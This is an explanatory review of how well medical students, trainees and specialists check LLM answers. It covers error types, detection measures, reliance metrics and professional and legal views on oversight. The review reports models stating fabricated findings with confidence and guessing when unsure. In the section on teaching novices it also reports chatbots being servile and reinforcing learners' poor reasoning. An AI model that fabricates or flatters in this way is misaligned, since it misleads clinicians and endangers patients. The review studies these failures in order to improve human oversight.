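# Who can check a chatbot's answers: novice and expert oversight of large language models in medicine

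## What it means to check a chatbot's answer, and how checking is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes answers in ordinary language. Its developers first train it to predict the next words in very large amounts of text, then train it to answer questions and follow instructions. Most people use LLMs through chatbots such as ChatGPT. Medical students and doctors ask chatbots about diagnosis and treatment, and companies sell LLM tools that turn the transcript of a consultation into a clinical note. LLMs make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is oversight, in which a person checks the output and can correct or reject it before it affects a patient. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

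Oversight works only if the person checking can tell a wrong answer from a right one. A second-year student and a specialist with twenty years of practice bring very different knowledge to this task. Researchers have measured how well people do it, but in ways that are often hard to compare. The results depend heavily on what kind of error a study used, what it asked people to do about the error, and how it scored them.

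### Why a wrong answer reads like a right one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare an LLM to a student who guesses when unsure of the answer to a hard exam question. They argue that training and testing reward guessing. Most of the tests that developers use to compare models give a better score to a model that guesses than to one that says it does not know. The model produces a guess by the same process as a well-founded statement, in the same vocabulary and usually with the same assurance. A person bluffing about a drug dose may hesitate or get the drug's name slightly wrong, but an LLM typically states a wrong dose in a clean sentence with the right units. A wrong output whose style gives the reader no warning can be called a "plausible error".

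Chatbot answers are harder to check in medicine than in many other fields, according to Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. In many other fields, users know enough to notice a mistake or can easily look it up, while patients often cannot judge medical advice at all. Medical knowledge also changes quickly, its jargon depends on context, and its concepts are so interdependent that a small early error can invalidate everything that follows.

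Such errors are commonly called "hallucinations", meaning model output that reads as fact but is false or unsupported by its sources. Kim and colleagues count any misleading medical content, while researchers who study note-taking software count only text that the consultation does not support. Two published hallucination rates may differ because the researchers counted different things.

### Four ways an answer can be wrong

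Fabrication is the most familiar kind of error. For example, a doctor talks to a patient with a cough but never examines the chest, and the LLM's note includes "lungs clear on examination". Anyone with the transcript can catch this by checking it for a chest examination.

An omission is harder to notice because there is no sentence for the reader to question. For example, a patient might mention a severe reaction to penicillin that the summary leaves out. To catch this, the checker has to go back to the source and know that the missing detail matters.

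Sometimes every fact in a chatbot's answer is correct but the conclusion is wrong. Suppose a model accurately describes a woman with a painful, swollen calf one week after a hip operation, then concludes that she has strained a muscle and needs rest. Comparing the answer with her medical record would not reveal the mistake. To catch it, the checker has to know that surgery raises the risk of a blood clot in the leg and that this patient needs a scan.

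A right answer can also come with a wrong explanation. Suppose a model tells a patient with advanced kidney disease to avoid ibuprofen because it raises blood sugar. The advice is good, but the reason is wrong. The error does not harm this patient, but a student who believes it may give ibuprofen to the next kidney patient, whose blood sugar is normal. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), a Chinese study of trainees in general practice, counted such cases separately. ChatGPT-4o answered 386 questions from a Chinese examination for general practitioners. It got 312 right, but senior doctors found faulty explanations for 13 of those. The study also has a category for the reverse, a wrong answer with a correct explanation.

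Spotting fabrications takes mostly patience and attention, but spotting wrong conclusions takes clinical knowledge. The gap between students and specialists would therefore probably be much wider in an experiment that uses wrong conclusions.

### How often the errors occur in clinical notes

The most detailed count of errors in notes comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. In each, GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, for 450 notes in all. Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two doctors assigned to each note. They checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of the note, and whether the note left out any relevant statements from the transcript. A clinician with more than 20 years of experience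 settled disagreements.

Their classification splits hallucinations into four types. A fabrication is information that does not appear in the transcript. A negation contradicts a clinically relevant fact, for example by recording a reported symptom as absent. A causality error gives a cause that nobody stated, and a contextual error mixes up unrelated topics. They sort omissions by what is missing: the current complaint, the background (past illnesses, medication, family and social history), or the explanation and plan. Any error is "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected.

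| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations and negations about 30%. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that tells colleagues and patients what to do next. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was far more likely to be major than an omission was, but omissions were so much more common that there were more than three major omissions for every major hallucination. A checker who reads only the finished note, looking for false statements, would therefore miss most of the major errors.

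The rates sound low because they are counted per sentence. They amount to roughly one major hallucination and three major omissions for every five notes. The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. One workflow, which made the model extract a list of facts before writing, produced 54 hallucinations in its 25 notes, while a structured prompt produced 9. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, now several generations old, and all the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product prompts were the starting point for the experiments. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a current product does, but the classification of errors will stay useful for longer. Earlier research cited in the paper found about one error and four omissions per note in notes that clinicians wrote themselves.

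To find these errors, two paid doctors checked each note, supported by a senior colleague and by software that highlighted the closest matching passage in the transcript, and few clinics check their notes that way.

### From medical student to senior specialist

The stages of a medical career have different names in different countries but follow much the same order. Students learn the science first and then see patients under supervision. After graduating, they spend a year or two as junior hospital doctors, then several more years training in a specialty, as residents in the United States or registrars in Britain. Doctors who finish this training become specialists, called attendings or consultants, and may practise for decades. General practitioners follow their own training route.

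Here, a "novice" is a medical student or a doctor early in training, and an "expert" is a clinician who has finished training and has years of practice in the task being checked. A senior heart surgeon is therefore not an expert when reviewing a chatbot's answer about a child's rash. People with no medical training are laypeople.

Published studies are looser about who counts as a novice or an expert. *Integrating AI into clinical education* separates the two clearly. Its trainees were about 26 years old on average, while the doctors who judged the model's answers had to have a senior title, a university post and more than ten years of clinical teaching. But in Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the 46 "physicians" range from three residents to 20 doctors with at least ten years of practice after residency. The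 wider research on how people use AI advice rarely involves experts, so its findings may or may not apply on a hospital ward. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and classed the participants in 20 of them as novices, meaning people without special knowledge of the subject.

### Spotting, resisting and correcting

Suppose a chatbot recommends three times the correct antibiotic dose for a small child. One doctor thinks the dose seems too high for the child's weight. She has spotted the error. Another doctor, who worked out a dose beforehand, sees that the chatbot's is different and keeps his own. He has resisted the error, possibly out of stubbornness and without working out what was wrong with the chatbot's answer. To correct the error, someone has to find the right dose and change the prescription before a nurse gives the drug.

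A person can manage one part of checking and fail at another. A student may sense that a dose is wrong without knowing the correct one. A resident may spot the error but doubt herself and accept the chatbot's answer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, where they define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong. They argue that to intervene, a person must understand that action is needed and have enough control to take it. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can leave people responsible for preventing harm without any real power to do so.

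One of their examples is software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The radiologist or emergency doctor who reads the scan uses the software's output to make an urgent decision. A senior radiologist audits those decisions, and a clinical safety officer monitors whether the software gets worse over time. All of them check the AI in some sense, but only the doctor reading the scan has to resist a wrong suggestion within minutes.

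Experiments usually test one part of checking. A questionnaire in which participants mark answers as correct or incorrect measures how well they spot errors. An experiment in which doctors answer a question, see the model's answer and may then change their own measures both how well they resist bad advice and how willing they are to take good advice. An experiment tests correction directly only when participants have to produce the right answer or fix the text.

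### Measuring the ability to spot errors

Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to analyse tasks such as noticing a faint tone against background noise. Spotting errors is a similar task, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying the theory to people who oversee AI. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects. Both are needed because a reviewer who rejects every answer has a perfect hit rate without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

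The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. The formula is based on the idea that every answer gives the reviewer some feeling that it is wrong, and that the strength of this feeling varies from answer to answer. Wrong answers give a stronger feeling on average, and d′ is the distance between the averages for wrong and right answers, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the reviewer cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

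Suppose a reviewer sees 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and rejects 60 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. She has made 60 correct rejections and 55 correct acceptances, so her accuracy is 115 out of 200, or 57.5%. Her d′ is z(0.60) − z(0.45), which is 0.25 + 0.13, or about 0.38. This is poor, and close to the d′ of 0.39 that *Integrating AI into clinical education* measured in trainees.

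A colleague who rejects only 20 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones has the same accuracy, (20 + 95) out of 200, or 57.5%, but his d′ is about 0.80. He is much better than she is at telling right answers from wrong ones, but much more reluctant to object. If he became suspicious enough to reject 45 right answers, as she does, the theory predicts that he would catch about 75 of the wrong ones. At present he lets 80 wrong answers through, while she lets through 40. These differences can't be seen from accuracy alone. Because a reviewer with a high d′ can still miss many wrong answers, d′ needs to be read alongside the hit rate.

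The mix of right and wrong answers also distorts accuracy. If only 100 answers in 1,000 are wrong, someone who accepts everything unread is 90% accurate. The first reviewer, rejecting right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, drops to 55.5% because she now rejects 405 right answers along with 60 wrong ones, though her d′ is unchanged. *Integrating AI into clinical education* gave its trainees equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so accepting everything would have scored 50%, compared with 77% on the complete set of 386 answers.

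How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on the stakes and on how often the model errs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the best rejection threshold: the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, multiplied by the stakes of judging a right answer and divided by the stakes of judging a wrong one. If nine answers in ten are right and missing an error matters nine times as much as a needless rejection, the threshold is 1, and the reviewer should reject any answer that looks more like an error than a correct answer. If missing an error matters ninety times as much, the threshold falls to 0.1, and she should reject on slight suspicion. The paper adds that a test that counts only caught errors rewards suspicion, so a fair test must also include true but surprising statements. Peh and colleagues are developing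 a commercial test of AI skills, though this part of their argument is textbook material.

Some papers reverse the terms. In *Integrating AI into clinical education*, a "hit" is a correct answer that the trainee accepted. This leaves d′ unchanged, but the "hit rate" becomes the share of correct answers accepted rather than the share of errors caught. Small samples also complicate d′. A reviewer who catches five errors out of five has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit and one extra case, giving 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. With so few errors per person, an individual's d′ is a rough estimate.

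### Measuring what people do with advice

To find out whether a doctor would give up a correct diagnosis because a chatbot disagreed, an experimenter needs the doctor's own answer before the doctor sees the chatbot's. A d′ from a right-or-wrong questionnaire does not measure this. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for experiments that collect a person's own answer first, and ten of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis use at least one of them.

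Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the model was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept their right answer when the model was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the ideal share as 1 for both. Neither measure counts cases in which the person and the model both start out right or both start out wrong.

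Those cases are left out deliberately. Under older measures, a doctor counts as "over-reliant" if she ends up with the same wrong answer as the model, even if she chose it before seeing any advice. She also gets credit for good judgement whenever she and the model happen to agree on the right answer.

Suppose two doctors answer the same 100 questions. Before seeing the model's answers, each doctor is right on 70, and the model is right on 80. For each doctor, both are right on 60 questions, only the model on 20, only the doctor on 10, and neither on 10. The first doctor copies the model every time, so her RAIR is 1 and her RSR is 0. The second switches to the model's answer on 12 of the 20 questions that only the model got right, for a RAIR of 0.6, and keeps his own answer on 8 of the 10 that only he got right, for an RSR of 0.8. Both finish with 80 right answers, but the first doctor offers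 no protection against the model's errors. Chanda and colleagues, who used both measures in their study of cited sources, similarly note that mean accuracy can rise while more doctors abandon right answers for wrong ones.

The doctor who copies the chatbot's answer is a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence points elsewhere. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, describes the danger that physicians will assume the AI's suggestion is accurate and think less for themselves. Automation bias differs from ignorance. A student who accepts a wrong diagnosis because he has never heard of the right one has no judgement of his own to override. The two look the same in an experiment that doesn't record people's answers before they see the chatbot's,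 although the student would presumably need to learn more medicine and the doctor would need more confidence to disagree with the chatbot.

RAIR and RSR can also be expressed in terms of signal detection. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, counting only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed. For yes-or-no questions, the hit rate is RAIR and the false alarm rate is 1 minus RSR, which gives the second doctor a d′ of about 1.1. When no first answer was recorded, the paper estimates acceptance from a control group that worked without AI. If 40% of that group and 70% of the advised group chose the model's answer, the advice raised the share choosing it by 30 of a possible 60 percentage points, an acceptance rate of one half. This method gives a group average, so it cannot identify which doctors changed their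 answers to match the model's.

All of these measures also depend on someone knowing which answers are wrong, usually a small panel. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged LLM answers about health. It found that panels generally had five members or fewer, most often clinicians from a single specialty, and commonly used scoring rules that the researchers had devised themselves. Even experts do not fully agree. Another review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, cites the finding by Kim and colleagues that evaluators reached only moderate agreement on the type of a hallucination and on how dangerous it was. If one specialist calls an answer unsafe and another calls it merely incomplete, whether a student who accepts it has missed an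 error may depend on which specialist's judgment is used.

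## Four views on who should do the checking

Someone has to decide whether to act on a chatbot's answer, even when specialists would disagree about it. Doctors' organisations mostly want a qualified professional to review each output and take responsibility for it. One alternative is to teach students and junior doctors to do much of the checking. Another is to design the tool and the workflow to help less experienced people check. Some researchers think hospitals should test and monitor the system instead of reading outputs one at a time. Hardly anyone holds only one of these views. Official guidance usually recommends a mixture, and the disagreement is mostly about what to rely on when a hospital cannot afford everything.

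### A licensed professional reviews every output

The argument for professional review starts from accountability, because a patient harmed by bad advice needs someone to answer for it. In the United States, state medical boards license and discipline doctors. According to *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the boards have authority over physicians who use AI but not over the AI, so the physician is "ultimately responsible" for its use. The policy is nonbinding, as a legal commentary on JD Supra notes, but FSMB represents the state boards.

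FSMB expects physicians to exercise judgement as part of their responsibility, and to have reasons for what they decide. A physician who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to explain why, and one who departs from it should write the reason down. Following the advice without a rationale may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. Even when the software is a "black box", too complex for anyone to trace its reasoning, the physician should offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output and explain why acting on that output meets the standard of care.

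Only someone who knows medicine can give such reasons. FSMB similarly says that, for consent, a physician must be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options independently, and that an AI-generated list of risks is no substitute for that conversation. Presumably a doctor who can do this can also notice when the AI's explanation is wrong.

The check also has to come early enough. The World Medical Association (WMA, 2025), an international federation of doctors' associations, is the strictest on this point. It wants a licensed physician, "rather than any user", to review all AI outputs and keep final authority over them before they affect a patient's care. A doctor can then quickly correct a wrong dose before it reaches the patient, which an auditor reviewing the figures a month later cannot do.

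FSMB also holds that physicians must review the records that AI writes for them. Inadequate records were the basis for 6% of the state boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

The World Health Organization (WHO) is less specific about who checks what. Its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) covers large multimodal models, which include LLMs and models that also accept images and other data. WHO wants "points of human supervision" upstream and downstream of the algorithm. It also recommends impact assessments, partly to keep people involved so that doctors and patients do not rely uncritically on false output. Neither recommendation requires a physician to read every answer.

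Supporters of professional review concede a fair amount to the other positions. FSMB wants more scrutiny for tools whose function is closer to the practice of medicine, which implies that some outputs need less. It also wants hospitals to regularly review how well their tools work. WMA accepts that AI may perform some "specific, well-defined tasks" independently under human accountability, which is hard to reconcile with having a physician review every output. It also wants to spare doctors unnecessary mental load, though reading every output carefully would take considerable mental effort.

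### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty, but a looser one than the WMA's. *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. *Article 26* requires hospitals and other organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", support them, and monitor how the systems operate.

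Neither article requires anyone to review every medical output. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act has no equivalent rule for medicine, where oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The two articles also don't define competence, so a hospital might take it to mean a licence, a specialist qualification or an afternoon's course.

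These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed stand-alone uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* counts medical devices among those products. The rules in their present form may never apply to medical devices. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a separate Commission proposal that would exempt these devices unless a later act imposed the high-risk requirements.

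WHO quotes a regulator who thinks a general-purpose model is unlikely to count as a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. Rules written for medical products may therefore not help a doctor who asks such a chatbot a question.

### Answering for an error one cannot see

Suppose an LLM drafts a discharge plan for a man with heart failure. The plan restarts a drug at a dose that suits most patients but is too high for his damaged kidneys. A resident reads the plan, finds it sensible and signs it. If most residents would have checked the kidney results, she was careless, so holding her responsible is fair and may make her colleagues more careful. But if most would have missed the problem, her signature gives the hospital someone to blame without making the patient safer.

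Gaube and colleagues warned about people who have responsibility without real power. The resident had the power to reject the plan but did not know enough to see why she should.

The FSMB's demand for a rationale would not have saved the patient. It helps with doctors who copy an answer without thinking, but a plausible error tends to come with a plausible rationale. The model will supply that rationale on request, and a doctor who believes it can repeat it to a medical board.

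The policy may even encourage an unsure doctor to agree with the AI. FSMB expects her to document why she departed from its advice and to defend that choice if the patient does badly. Her reason should generally be that the advice fell below the standard of care. An experienced doctor can often make that argument, but a junior doctor who only senses that a dose is too high may not be able to, and accepting the advice is easier.

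A licence is also a rough guide to who can spot an error. Under the WMA's rule, a newly licensed doctor or a psychiatrist could approve a child's antibiotic dose, while a pharmacist with twenty years in a children's hospital could only advise.

Defenders of professional review can reply that responsibility begins with the decision to use the tool. FSMB holds that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. By this reasoning, a doctor who cannot check a chatbot's answers should not use it. This argument is good for a doctor who runs her own practice but much weaker for a resident, who usually works with whatever the hospital has installed.

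The same organisations therefore spread some of the responsibility. FSMB wants hospitals and insurers that select AI tools to give physicians training and reports on each tool's performance. WMA keeps final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment with the physician, but wants legal liability to be "shared and proportional" among developers, physicians and healthcare organisations. WHO suggests governments could hold developers and providers responsible for false content they took no steps to correct or avoid. It would also hold a hospital accountable for offering a tool despite clear warning that the tool was wrong for its setting. Such rules give the people who can improve a tool a reason to do so, but do not help the resident work out which plans are wrong.

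### Teaching novices to check

Many trainees already have to judge AI answers without a senior colleague at hand. *Augmenting apprenticeship* (Tran, Schuwirth and colleagues, 2026) discusses trainee general practitioners, who often work alone with intermittent supervision and must make their own decisions. If these doctors use chatbots, they are the ones checking the answers, whatever the official policy is, so teaching them to do it well seems an obvious step.

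The case holds only if people can learn much of what checking requires without decades of practice. Comparing a note with a transcript takes patience and method. Instructors can teach students to look for what a summary leaves out as well as what it gets wrong, and to recognize how LLMs typically fail. Tran and colleagues want trainees to understand that a chatbot, unlike a search engine, composes its answers from statistical patterns and often obscures where the content came from. They also warn that chatbots tend to be polite and servile, and so may reinforce a learner's poor reasoning.

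Senior doctors have no obvious advantage in this part of the job, since most trained before chatbots existed. FSMB and WMA both want continuing education about AI for qualified physicians too. WHO's list of topics for health workers includes how models reach their outputs, how far anyone can understand that process, and how to avoid automation bias.

Tran and colleagues want educators to get trainees into the habit of questioning a chatbot's reasoning, and assessments to test safe use of AI along with medical knowledge. But they admit that staying critical is "easier said than done", and they worry that frequent use of AI will weaken the judgement that checking requires, because trainees develop it through effort and their own mistakes. They write more about learning with AI than about overseeing it. They do not regard AI as a substitute for supervision, and they never argue that a well-taught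 trainee could replace a senior reviewer.

A larger difficulty is that teaching students about chatbots does not teach them medicine. A student may know that LLMs make confident mistakes and still not know that a swollen calf after a hip operation suggests a blood clot. Such teaching is therefore more likely to help students catch fabrications and omissions than wrong conclusions, unless it also covers the relevant medicine, which takes years to learn.

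European legislators have relaxed the AI Act's general training duty. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), organisations need only take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The legislators reasoned that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, still requires competent, trained overseers for high-risk systems.

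### Building the tool around the person

Once a doctor has read the chatbot's diagnosis, she can no longer offer a fully independent one. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) therefore want clinicians to record their own judgement in every case before they see the model's answer, and to treat disagreement as a safety signal. The proposal is for clinicians in general, but it could be especially useful to a novice. She would not have to work out what is wrong with the model's answer, because the disagreement itself is reason enough to get a second opinion.

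Good design can also show checkers information they would otherwise need to know. The software that Asgari and colleagues gave their doctors did this with passages of the transcript. A prescribing tool could show the kidney results beside the proposed dose, and the resident with the heart failure patient might then have caught the error.

The law and professional guidance give this view some support. Article 14 makes developers responsible for "appropriate human-machine interface tools", and the WMA wants outputs that the intended users can understand, whether physicians, other health workers or patients.

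The argument is strongest where no expert is available. A trainee alone in a remote clinic has no specialist to review her work, so she must choose between a well-designed tool and her own unaided judgement. Tran and colleagues think AI could provide some of the feedback that trainees in rural posts lack. Such a trainee might still satisfy the WMA's rule, since she is a doctor. But in a clinic where nurses work without a doctor, the rule would keep AI out of patient care, and patients would avoid its risks but also lose any benefit it offers.

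WHO warns that training data under-represent low- and middle-income countries, and that a model may recommend care meant for a different setting. Errors could therefore be most common in poor and remote settings, where the person checking has the least support. Amoei and colleagues would send disagreements between clinician and model to an independent second clinician, but a remote clinic may not have one. A telephone line to a specialist would help, but it would again take up expert time.

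Each design feature also tends to address one kind of error. A link to the transcript exposes an invented examination finding but doesn't help the checker judge whether an accurately sourced treatment plan is wise.

### Testing the system instead of reading its answers

A hospital may use the same LLM for clinic notes, discharge summaries, translation and advice, and each new use produces more outputs. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that overseeing every task separately is impractical at that scale. They also think it is undesirable because it hides weaknesses that the tasks share.

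Kellogg and colleagues criticise hospitals that monitor each LLM application in isolation. They propose capability-based monitoring, which tracks an ability such as summarising across all the tasks that depend on it. In their hypothetical example, a hospital's LLM loses information when a patient's record is very long. Details occasionally go missing from notes, discharge instructions and summaries of hospital stays, but staff see the pattern only when they pool the reports from all three. A doctor who reads a single note is even less able to see it, since she sees one omission at most.

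A human check also adds less safety than it appears to if the person and the model fail on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with an invented audit of 1,000 cases, in which clinicians first work without the model. Only the clinician is wrong in 80 cases, only the model in 60, and both in 15. Overall, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% of cases, or about 7 in 1,000. The rate in the audit, called the double-fault rate, is 15 in 1,000, about twice as high. In those 15 cases, even a conscientious reviewer may well approve the model's mistake because she has no better answer. The model's accuracy alone doesn't reveal this overlap, so Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure it before they adopt a tool. They complain that official guidance repeatedly calls for human oversight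 but seldom specifies at what point in the work a person should step in, or how a hospital can find out whether the checking helps.

One objection to monitoring is that it measures how often errors occur but doesn't identify the individual cases. A hospital may know that one treatment plan in a hundred contains a serious error without knowing which patient is about to receive one.

Supporters of monitoring accept part of this. Kellogg and colleagues expect that very high-risk uses will still need human oversight. They also want professionals to practise important tasks regularly without AI, because a hospital cannot easily switch off a faulty model if its staff have lost their skills. Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to use their own judgement in every case, and named people to have the power to pause the tool. But Amoei and colleagues would have reviewers concentrate on cases with a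 warning sign, such as an unsupported citation or a rare presentation, instead of checking a fixed share of outputs.

Monitoring still requires experts, because an audit is possible only where someone can establish the right answer. In medicine, that person is usually a senior clinician. Much of the expert's work moves from individual patients to test cases.

### Where the facts could change minds

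The disagreement is partly about values, because some people will want a named doctor to be responsible for every decision however well the software performs. Most of the remaining disagreement depends on facts researchers can measure.

If students and trainees can catch most of a chatbot's wrong answers without help, hospitals have little reason to reserve the checking for senior staff. But if students and trainees do barely better than chance, their approval is little evidence that an answer is right, and it is risky if it reassures everyone else.

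Professional rules also rest on the assumption that qualified doctors are better at checking a chatbot's answers. They know more medicine, but that knowledge may not stop them from accepting a wrong answer that is confident and well written. If experienced doctors give up correct judgements almost as readily as residents do, a senior doctor's sign-off provides accountability but little protection against errors.

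Even if experience does protect against a chatbot's errors, there may not be enough experienced doctors to do the checking. Hospitals already have to ration doctors' time for supervising colleagues such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A specialist with hundreds of outputs to approve in a day will skim them, even if a rule requires her to review each one.

The remaining proposals are all meant to narrow the gap between novices and experts, but each could fail. Teaching might make people more suspicious of every answer without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations and citations might help people check answers, or might only make wrong answers more persuasive. A second model could screen the first one's output at any hour and at little cost, but it might be prone to the same errors.

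## How often students and trainees catch wrong answers

Researchers have tested how well LLMs answer medical exam questions far more often than whether people notice the wrong answers. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* included 21 sources, only five of them empirical. The few experiments and surveys of students and trainees had widely varying results. One group of students rejected more than 90% of the wrong answers they saw, while only 20% of another group found the mistake in the answer they were given. The groups differed in how well they knew the subject, how suspicious they were and what the researchers asked them to do.

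### Trainees who accepted most of what they read

*Integrating AI into clinical education* tested trainee general practitioners at four Chinese hospitals. The researchers had a pool of 87 faulty ChatGPT-4o answers, including the 13 right answers with wrong explanations. They showed the trainees equal numbers of faulty and sound answers and asked them to mark each one correct, incorrect or uncertain. The trainees did this in groups so that nobody could look anything up.

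The analysis included 137 of the 142 trainees who returned a questionnaire. Their mean accuracy was 55%. The median trainee accepted 86% of the correct answers and 74% of the wrong ones, and so caught about one error in four. The trainees' d′ was only 0.39 because those two acceptance rates are so close. The researchers excluded the other five questionnaires because they had "all correct answers", which probably means that those trainees had approved everything, so the trainees' real performance may have been slightly worse.

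The researchers sorted the errors by type but broke down the trainees' results by exam section and by the kind of thinking a question required, so the study can't show whether a wrong explanation is harder to catch than a wrong answer. Trainees struggled most with the clinical cases, where both their accuracy and their d′ were lower than on the three sections of single questions. ChatGPT-4o also did badly on the cases, where experts found only 44% of its answers correct. The trainees judged the cases more strictly, so they seem to have sensed that these answers were less reliable, but they were worse at identifying the wrong ones.

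As the questions moved from recalling facts to evaluating a situation, the trainees' accuracy fell but their d′ rose. The researchers attributed this to the different formulas for the two measures, but a likelier reason is the mix of right and wrong answers. ChatGPT-4o's answers to the evaluation questions were faulty 70% of the time, compared with 11% to 23% at the other levels, so the trainees probably saw far more errors there. Someone who accepts 86% of right answers and 74% of wrong ones will be 74% accurate when a fifth of the answers are wrong, but only 44% accurate when 70% are wrong, even though their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hasn't changed.

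The researchers also looked at which trainees were stricter, meaning more likely to reject an answer, right or wrong. Frequent users of AI had about ten times the odds of being strict, perhaps because they had already caught ChatGPT in a mistake. But only 8% of the trainees, or about 11 people, said they used AI frequently, so the tenfold figure is very uncertain. Trainees who answered quickly also tended to be stricter. The paper is inconsistent about a third factor. Its abstract links strictness to a better understanding of AI, but its results section links it to less familiarity with AI. The odds ratio of 0.16 fits the results section better, if higher scores meant more familiarity.

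Strictness is not skill, though, and none of these findings identifies the trainees who were good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Students who doubted right answers too

Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, tested final-year students at Imperial College London during revision teaching in January 2024, about eight weeks before their final exams. The students saw ten exam questions with answers from GPT-3.5, half of which were wrong. They judged whether each answer was correct and noted what information they based their decision on. The analysis covers the 148 students who consented.

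On the median question, 61% of students judged the answer correctly, or 56% once the researchers excluded those who gave a vague or inaccurate reason. This is almost the same as the Chinese trainees' 55%, but the students were much more likely to reject an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Averaged across the questions, they rejected about 71% of the wrong answers, nearly three times the trainees' rate, and accepted only 57% of the right ones. They rejected right answers at three times the trainees' rate. These averages give a rough d′ of 0.7, which is better than the trainees' but still low.

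The setting may explain the students' suspicion, since a lecturer who asks whether an AI's exam answers are right implies that some are wrong. The students did best on the first two questions, about breathlessness and an irregular heartbeat, where at least 80% recognized that GPT-3.5 was wrong. Only 47% believed its correct answer about a patient with loss of vision. By then about 40% of the students had stopped responding, and it is not known how well they would have done.

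Waldock and colleagues mainly wanted to know which teaching had helped. In 72% of comments on the school's most valuable teaching, students named the pathology module or interactive case-based sessions built around questions. Of the accurate reasons students gave for their judgements, 62% included a specific pathology test, 24% a blood marker and 14% a symptom. Students also used online notes and question banks from outside the school. Only 5% were familiar with "clinical prompt engineering", the careful wording of medical instructions to an LLM.

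These are the students' own opinions, and 43% of the students did not answer the question about teaching. The researchers did not compare students who had more pathology teaching with those who had less. Still, the comments fit the idea that catching a wrong conclusion takes medical knowledge. Waldock and colleagues argue that students are not ready to appraise an LLM's output on a topic if they lack background knowledge of it.

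### Students with time, sources and a grade at stake

A lecture gives people little chance to check an answer properly. Dang and Nguyen, in *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, tested 211 second-year economics and management students at a UK business school under much better conditions. The students had to assess an answer from ChatGPT as part of their econometrics coursework. In Innovation News Network's *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?*, the two researchers add that the question carried 15% of the assessment's marks, that the instructions told students to judge the econometrics and ignore the style, and that students had plenty of resources to consult. Only 20% identified the error. (The companion paper, Dang and Nguyen's *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, at one point gives 20% as the share who missed it, but this is a slip.)

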